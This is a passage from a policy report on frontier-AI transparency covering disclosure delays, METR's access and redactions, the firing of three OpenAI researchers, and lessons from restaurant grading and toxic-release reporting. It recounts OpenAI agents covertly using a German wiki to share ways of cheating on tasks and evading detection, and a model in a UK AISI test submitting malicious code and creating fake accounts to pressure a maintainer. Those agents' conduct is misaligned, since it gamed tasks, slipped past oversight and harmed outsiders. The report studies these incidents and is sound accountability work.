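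OpenAI told the public the next day, but the details took much longer to come out. By July 24, neither company had given the exact date of the attack (Fortune, 2026). On August 6, Fortune reported that the agents had been passing notes for months. OpenAI published its full timeline about three months after its staff first saw the agents passing notes.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. SB 53's rule on loss of control did not apply because nobody was hurt.

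Europe's code of practice is stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. If the attack qualified and OpenAI learned of it on July 20, its report was due by July 25, though the public would not have seen that report.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

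Another group of OpenAI agents was active over the same weeks, but the public heard about it much later. The agents turned DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on their tasks and avoid detection. Willison dates their first posts there to May 24. A human moderator noticed on June 2 and began cleaning up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, then stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

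It is less clear when OpenAI knew. The researchers who uncovered the activity, led by the Nightingale Collective, found that visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the site before the posts abruptly stopped. They inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. Reuters revealed the episode on September 4 in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which cited two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet.

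Both accounts could be true if employees stopped the agents in June and senior officials heard about it later. In that case, somebody at OpenAI had seen agents coordinating through an outside website nearly three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The researchers found the posts in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On September 5 OpenAI confirmed the episode and acknowledged not disclosing it. The company had treated the episode as a case of misalignment and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

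U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that the company refused to answer.

The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies the date of receipt as the crucial detail, because the AI Act requires companies to report without undue delay.

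The code may not have required a report, since a little-used wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into any of its categories. If the 15-day limit for serious harm applied, a report filed on September 7 was on time only if OpenAI became aware of the episode on or after August 23. A rule like this has to specify whose awareness counts, because an engineer may notice a problem months before an executive does.

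The full extent of the activity is still uncertain. OpenAI's statement referred to wiki sites in the plural, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) mentions signs that agents had misused other websites as well.

People who rely on public databases may get even the year of an incident wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entries include AI-generated summaries of press reports. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the start of the same episode to spring 2024.

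OpenAI responded on September 16 with a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It also released six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) treated these as new disclosures in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI now has a standard for disclosure, but it wrote the standard itself and can change it.

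### A government test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

This time a government body had the records from the start because it was running the test. In October it published an analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own assessment, in which it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The public had detailed accounts from both about three months after the event.

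UK AISI had also replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A short incident notice would probably have left out this finding, which matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do.

SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer. Europe's code may have applied, depending on whether an attack that did no damage can count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

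### What companies publish about their main models

Outsiders need routine information as well as news of incidents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which specifies something a company should disclose. Thirty-four indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, and the rest concern the model itself and its use. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, and invited companies to clarify their practices.

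The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use for training, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

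Companies are more open about their tests of capabilities and risks, but often don't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025. The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators that year and made several more demanding. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting.

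Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so its next edition could show whether companies now publish more. But its scores are based only on what companies disclose, so they can't reveal whether companies are leaving out incidents.

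### What would settle the question

Outsiders know only about the incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so they can't tell how many stay hidden. An examiner with access to a company's logs could find out by drawing a random sample of monitoring alerts and security reports from one quarter, deciding which were serious without knowing which the company had disclosed, and then checking how many of the serious ones it had disclosed. The company's public record would be a fair guide if it had disclosed 36 of 40 serious incidents, but not if it had disclosed only four.

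For each incident in the comparison, the company should also record when an employee first noticed it, when senior staff heard about it, and when officials and the public did. A long delay before senior staff heard would suggest poor internal communication, and a long delay after that would suggest reluctance to disclose.

Outsiders could make a rougher estimate without access, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a company discloses 12 incidents in a year, independent researchers find 10 by searching the internet, and 4 appear on both lists. The company disclosed 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If it disclosed the same share of all incidents, there were about 30. The true number would be higher if both lists tended to include the same conspicuous cases, and the method would miss incidents that left no trace outside the company.

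OpenAI and the European Commission could resolve part of the wiki case now. OpenAI could publish the date an employee first saw the agents' posts, and the Commission could publish the date it received the company's report.

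## Whether examiners can see enough and publish what they find

An examiner who works inside an AI company can learn of problems that the company has not announced. The public benefits only if the examiner can see the right records and publish what they show. In the main cases of 2025 and 2026, examiners saw a great deal and published their conclusions, including some that the companies disputed or would rather have avoided. The companies still controlled most of the evidence, so readers had to take much of it on trust. Nearly all this experience comes from one examiner, METR, and other examiners may get better or worse terms.

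### A pilot with four companies

In its early 2026 pilot, METR could test the strongest models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in-house and read the models' unedited written reasoning. The four companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

METR grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity to judge whether the companies' AI agents could start a rogue deployment. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop, and it expected that to change substantially within months.

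METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which non-public details METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. No company could veto that report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its work for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response.

A weaker term let a company leave the pilot without the public hearing about it, provided the company had not yet approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies join a study like this, and their monitoring catches 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 40% of harmful actions, an average of 74%. If the company with the weakest monitoring leaves silently, readers see an average of 82.5% and have no reason to suspect that the lowest figure is missing. METR did not report that any company had left its pilot, but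 readers would have seen the same thing if one had.

Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. Several interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without any note in the text.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies and has described how this affected the pilot. Partly for this reason, it gave companies the option to leave silently, and it objected only to redactions that seemed fairly serious. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

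Dropping a weak claim is normally good practice, but a critic who didn't need to stay on good terms with the companies might have looked for evidence to strengthen it. METR stands by its conclusions, and its findings about the four companies as a group seem reasonably solid. The lack of criticism of a particular company is much less reliable as evidence that the company did well. METR wants future assessments to follow clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

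### Redactions that METR could read

METR could see more clearly what was missing when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage. "Sabotage risk" is Anthropic's term for the danger that a model will act by itself, against people's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full text of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the version it planned to publish, and a draft critique by its own stress-testing team.

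METR described what kind of material Anthropic had redacted and considered whether the stated reasons were sound. It then weighed the company's interests against the public's and checked whether any of the missing material affected its own disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how its models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic made them to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the material fell into those two categories, and thought that publishing it would have helped readers little or even done harm. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked the redactions in the text, so readers could assume that the rest was complete.

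To trust the report, a reader needed to know that neither Opus 4 nor Opus 4.1 was dramatically more capable than the model before it. Anthropic had removed its evidence for this, but METR persuaded it to add a summary. Anthropic then explained that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which adjusts the computing power used in training for improvements in training methods, but it did not give readers the figure.

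The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier issues. This depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

METR again read the unredacted text when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the argument was weak in several places. Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour had missed some minor misconduct, and METR suspected that the model had sometimes detected that it was being tested. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Examiners will not have that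 evidence for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

A company can also hold back evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR saw some of this evidence through other projects and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. Judged by the number of redactions, this report would seem more open than the 2025 sabotage report, although an outsider had read and judged everything removed from the sabotage report.

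### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

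Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's access exceeded its expectations. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so the assessment rests on records and interviews.

Its main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

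METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by only about 20% without AI's help. METR based the 80% figure on evidence of very different quality. In informal polls, for example, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run.

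Access to internal data made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could have interpreted the data as steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Scores for unreleased models made that explanation much less likely.

Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other scientists might have read it differently. In 2025 METR had called Anthropic's redactions reasonable. This time it reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgement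 "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa recounts.

METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, the public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

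In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was not false, because its best estimate was below two. But no measurement of research speed is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. If, for example, the company privately saw a 40% chance that the factor was above two, a regulator that investigates at 25% or more would act on the private version but not on the public one. Readers learned only in November that Anthropic had been less sure than it sounded, and only because an examiner had read both versions.

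### What secrecy protects

Companies give three main reasons for withholding evidence: it would endanger the public, speed up other developers or reveal trade secrets.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of a discovery because publishing them could endanger the public. The companies announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

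This is a strong case for secrecy. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to newer standards built on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If they published the method now, attackers could use it against everyone who had not yet moved. But the companies also note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Others may find the same weaknesses, so secrecy can only give people more time to move.

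Secrecy also made the official warnings hard to interpret. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

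Both could be accurate, since a weakness might threaten a few valuable secrets long before it threatened everyone, but outsiders had no way to tell. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the warnings unsettled markets and that officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people. Bitcoin owners still do not know whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that protects their money.

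A company should not make this kind of decision alone, because it cannot know what foreign spies have already discovered. Government specialists are better placed to judge, but they have their own interests. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to keep a weakness secret. In this case it urged people to switch, which counts against that suspicion. Independent cryptographers, sworn to secrecy, could still check whether the danger justified each omission and set a date for publishing the details.

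Anthropic gave the second reason, the risk of speeding up rivals, for its November redactions. This reason is harder to assess because Anthropic benefits from withholding the details. If less careful rivals copied a faster training method, everyone might be in more danger, but Anthropic would also lose part of its lead. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other laboratories how to go faster. A reader cannot tell how much each concern influenced the decision.

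This reason applies much better to information about how a company sped up its research than to information about how much faster it became. Anthropic already publishes some information of the second kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Such summaries might encourage rivals to race, but they would not show rivals how to speed up their own research. An examiner who has read the evidence could decide which kind of information each redaction covers, and a regulator could settle disputes.

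Trade secrets are the most familiar of the three. If a competitor learns one, the company that owned it loses the most. Courts have long weighed such losses, and a company can usually show a secret to an official in confidence and still protect it. The judge in xAI's case over training data expected the company to say fairly specifically what its secrets were. An AI company that wants to black out part of a safety report could meet the same expectation, at least in a confidential filing.

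These reasons overlap, as the examples below suggest. The answers are judgements made without seeing the material, and someone who had seen it might change several of them.

| What the company withheld | Would it help attackers? | Would it help rivals? | Would it help the public judge the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models found the cryptographic weaknesses | Yes, until people change their encryption | Probably | A little |
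| Names of the affected algorithms | Somewhat, by narrowing the search | Somewhat | Yes, people would know whether they are exposed |
| Dates of the discoveries | Probably very little | A little | Yes, they would show how quickly the companies warned officials |
| How Anthropic filters data and trains its models | Possibly | Yes | Somewhat |
| Anthropic's private doubts about its speed-up in August | No | Very little | Yes |

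The last row should most trouble anyone inclined to trust companies' redactions, because none of the three reasons does much to justify leaving those doubts out of the public report. It is also hard to justify withholding the dates of the cryptographic discoveries for long, although an attacker might conceivably learn something from them.

Readers could better tell good reasons for redaction from bad ones if every redaction carried a label. The label could state the reason, who outside the company had agreed to it and when someone would review it. These labels would reveal little, and a company that marked nearly everything "danger to the public" would attract attention. Mowshowitz, like the journalist Kelsey Piper before him, proposes the more forceful remedy of having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them as a condition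 of getting the report at all.

### How independent METR is

Readers who cannot see the evidence need good reason to trust the person who did. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and relies on donations. For the November assessment, METR had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It could probably afford to pay for such access, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donations avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, though a donor who owned shares in an AI company would also have a financial interest.

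Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, and that money is only part of the problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

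The complaint about authority is the strongest. When Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators in September, he compared them to supervisors working inside banks. But unlike a bank, Anthropic can dismiss them after a critical report. The complaint about staff also has some force, because the November assessment took only about 27 person-weeks.

METR's record counts somewhat in its favour. It has publicly said that one Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the models covered by another had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The second criticism appeared in the month when Anthropic planned to go public. The finding that progress had doubled in pace is weaker evidence that METR will publish unwelcome results, since some investors may have been pleased to hear it. This record doesn't show what METR left out, and its account of the pilot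 indicates that relationships were sometimes a factor in what it omitted.

The social ties are difficult to avoid because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another. Rules could reduce the problem by requiring evaluators to disclose close relationships with a company's employees, keeping people with such ties off that company's assessments, and making evaluators wait a year or two before taking a job there. Under ARI's plan, the money would also pass through a regulator's fund, and the government would choose one of the two verifiers.

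Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criteria, but it cannot do this work without the access Anthropic gives it. The same is true of any other evaluator, including SecureBio and Accenture, which Anthropic is also working with. Only a legal right of access would remove this operational dependence.

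Companies also reasonably worry that an examiner holding secrets from several rivals will attract attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

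These incidents weaken the case for letting examiners keep large copies of a company's data. They are a weaker reason to keep examiners out, since an examiner can read sensitive records on the company's computers and take away only notes. METR described both incidents publicly on August 31, about five months after the first and three months after the second. Examiners, like the companies they study, may need a deadline for disclosing their failures.

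### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An examiner also needs employees who feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about whether employees do. Korbak and Balesni had helped lead the 2025 paper on reading models' written reasoning. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

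A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company denied the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not describe the breach more specifically, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

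The researchers had already given their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

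Each side could be partly right. A company that admits outside examiners still has legitimate secrets, and permission to speak to METR doesn't cover sharing all of them. But a company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. OpenAI hasn't published the messages, or enough detail about the rule, for outsiders to decide between these explanations.

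The dismissals may affect future examinations whatever OpenAI's motives were. The researchers feared that the way the company talked about their departure had discouraged open disagreement about safety, a concern CBS News also covered in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Suppose an examiner asks an engineer whether a monitoring tool has ever failed. If the engineer doesn't know which answers could get them fired, the safest reply is to refer the examiner to a manager. The examiner may then never learn which records to open, even with full access to them.

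California's whistleblower rules would help only partly, because they protect employees who report to the authorities or a superior but not those who report to an outside evaluator. A company could fill this gap in its agreement with an evaluator by listing the subjects on which employees may speak freely, naming someone who can quickly decide doubtful cases, and promising not to punish anyone who follows the agreement in good faith.

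Evaluators can also use whistleblowing as evidence. During its 2025 sabotage review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. The answer would be more reliable if it came from the people who receive whistleblower complaints, because managers may not know about an anonymous one.

### How to find out

A small panel with permission to see everything could test companies' redactions. Each member would read the same random sample of 50 passages removed by one company and independently record whether publishing each one would endanger the public, speed up rivals, reveal a trade secret or do none of these. If the members found a good reason for removing 45 of the passages, readers could trust that company's redactions fairly well. If they found no good reason for removing 20, readers should assume that the company was sometimes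 protecting its image. The panel could check a year later which passages still needed to stay secret.

Researchers could also test how much the redactions change readers' conclusions. They could give one group of experts the public version of an assessment like METR's and a similar group the full version under a duty of confidentiality, then ask both to estimate the acceleration. If the first group answered 1.8 and the second 2, the public would have lost little. If the first group answered 1.2 instead, publishing the examiner's conclusions would be a poor substitute for publishing the evidence.

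To test whether relying on a company's goodwill affects an examiner's conclusions, two examiners with different funders and no shared staff could assess the same companies and write down their conclusions before comparing them. At the start, they should name every company that agrees to take part, so that none can leave unnoticed. If the examiner that relied more on a company's goodwill repeatedly reached the more favorable conclusion, that would be good evidence of an effect. One disagreement would not be enough, since the evidence often allows more than one reading.

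An arbitrator acceptable to both sides could examine the OpenAI dismissals by reading the policy, the researchers' messages to METR and records of how the company had treated similar breaches. Those records would support the researchers' account if employees who shared comparable information for reasons unrelated to safety had received only a warning, and OpenAI's account if the company had dismissed them too.

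## Whether published information reaches the public and changes conduct

Even a thorough, unredacted examiner's report changes nothing unless somebody reads it and then does something that matters to the company. Governments have required companies to publish facts about food, pollution and finances for decades, and researchers have studied the results. Disclosure has usually worked best where a particular group had both a use for the information and some power over the company. For frontier AI, that group is more likely to be officials, investors and specialists than ordinary users.

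### From a published fact to a changed product

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes the intended process as a cycle. A law makes a company publish information it would otherwise have kept private. People who learn of it change what they buy, where they invest or what they campaign against. The company notices, works out why, and changes its product or practices. Any change in behaviour counts as an effect, but Fung and colleagues call a policy effective only if the company's response serves the law's purpose. A nutrition labelling law meant to improve health would not be effective if food companies responded by selling low-fat biscuits that were high in sugar and made nobody healthier.

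The cycle stops if any step fails. People need a real choice, and they must get the information while they are choosing, in a form they understand. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions. Safety sheets about workplace chemicals fell short because workers understood only about 60% of the contents and few could change jobs in response.

Fung and colleagues reviewed the research on eight American policies. Ordinary people were often not the ones who used the information.

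| What the law makes public | Who mainly used it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Investors and analysts | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene | Diners | Highly effective |
| Banks' mortgage lending by race, sex and income | Advocacy groups and bank regulators | Highly effective |
| Nutrition | Educated, health-conscious shoppers | Moderately effective |
| Toxic releases | Legislators and regulators | Moderately effective |
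| Workplace chemicals | Employers choosing what to buy | Moderately effective |
| Deaths after heart surgery | Few patients or doctors | Ineffective |
| Plant closures | Few workers | Ineffective |

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with their hygiene grade. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

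Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before hygiene grade cards were introduced. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than one with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. Inspectors might only have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. These fell by 20% compared with the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens had become cleaner.

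That last result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Cases were already falling across the region. Suppose admissions drop by 30% in Los Angeles and 10% in the rest of the state, so that grading seems to explain the extra 20 points. If neighbouring counties that changed nothing also see a 30% drop, something other than grading must explain it. Ho and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties.

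Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but reported that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when they compared it with the rest of Southern California. The evidence that people became healthier is therefore weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so there is still good evidence that customers responded and restaurants got better grades.

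A grade is also only as reliable as the inspection behind it. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict whether a restaurant would be clean at a later inspection, and the system diverted inspectors from serious hazards to disputes over grades. Restaurants at least had government inspectors, while AI companies mostly inspect themselves.

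### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that they fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023.

It is much harder to say that publication caused the decline. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers have no earlier trend for comparison. Companies supplied their own figures, and some reported reductions came from new ways of estimating releases.

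Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for causes other than disclosure that could explain why oil refineries had become cleaner. Much of the improvement seemed to be a by-product of ordinary rules on other air pollutants. Toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants.

Bui also doubted that investors had punished polluters. Earlier studies found that polluters' shares fell when the data came out, but those studies treated each company as a separate test even though every company's figures appeared on the same day. Any other bad news that day could have looked like a reaction to the data. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant reaction for oil companies. The inventory most likely reduced pollution through state and local governments, which used it to write stricter rules.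 Refineries in states with specific targets for reducing toxic pollution released less relative to their output than refineries elsewhere.

### Readers with more time than the public

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure generally do not achieve their goals. For such a law to work, legislators must pick the right facts, companies must present them clearly, and people must read, understand and act on them. Each new notice also competes with the others for attention. If 10% of a chatbot's users opened its safety report, half of them understood it and a fifth of those switched to a competitor, the company would lose 1% of its users.

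In their case against disclosure, Ben-Shahar and Schneider made an exception for short, simple ratings and, as Ho notes, used restaurant grades as their model. The health benefits of those grades are now in doubt, so their case looks somewhat stronger than when they made it.

Defenders of disclosure usually reply that it can work even if most people don't read it. Few shareholders study a company's accounts, but analysts do, and the share price reflects what they find. Few workers could use the chemical safety sheets, yet in one early survey 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals. In the clearest example, advocacy groups used mortgage data to build public cases against particular banks. Regulators considered a bank's lending record when deciding whether to approve a merger, so a bank that wanted to merge had a strong reason to negotiate with its critics.

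Disclosure about frontier AI depends even more on such readers. A customer who leaves a careless AI developer is still exposed to any catastrophe that developer causes, whereas a diner can avoid a dirty restaurant's germs by eating elsewhere. Bui makes a similar point about factories, whose pollution does not usually make their products less useful to the buyer. Business customers have a more direct interest, because an AI agent that breaks rules could damage their own systems. An insurer that could compare developers' monitoring could charge more to those whose monitoring was weak. Journalists can embarrass a company, investors can sell its shares, and regulators can order it to change.

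Experience with hospitals suggests two ways that disclosure could fail. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) explains that states struggled to enforce the reporting of medical errors because few people are present when one occurs. Misconduct by an internal AI agent may have no human witness at all. Published death rates also had a harmful effect in Pennsylvania, where more than half of the heart surgeons surveyed said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. An AI developer that expects a bad test result to bring a lawsuit might similarly avoid the tests most likely to produce one.

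### What the public wants and what it expects

In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. About three quarters thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a picture, video or text came from AI, but 53% were not confident that they could. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. These surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's minds.

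People can want rules without knowing how fast the technology is moving. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

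Secrecy may explain part of this pattern, since company leaders see new models first, but it can't explain all of it. Superforecasters read public information unusually diligently, and they still did about as badly as people who may have read very little. Publishing more test scores would probably help less than explaining what existing scores imply.

### Rating the companies' promises

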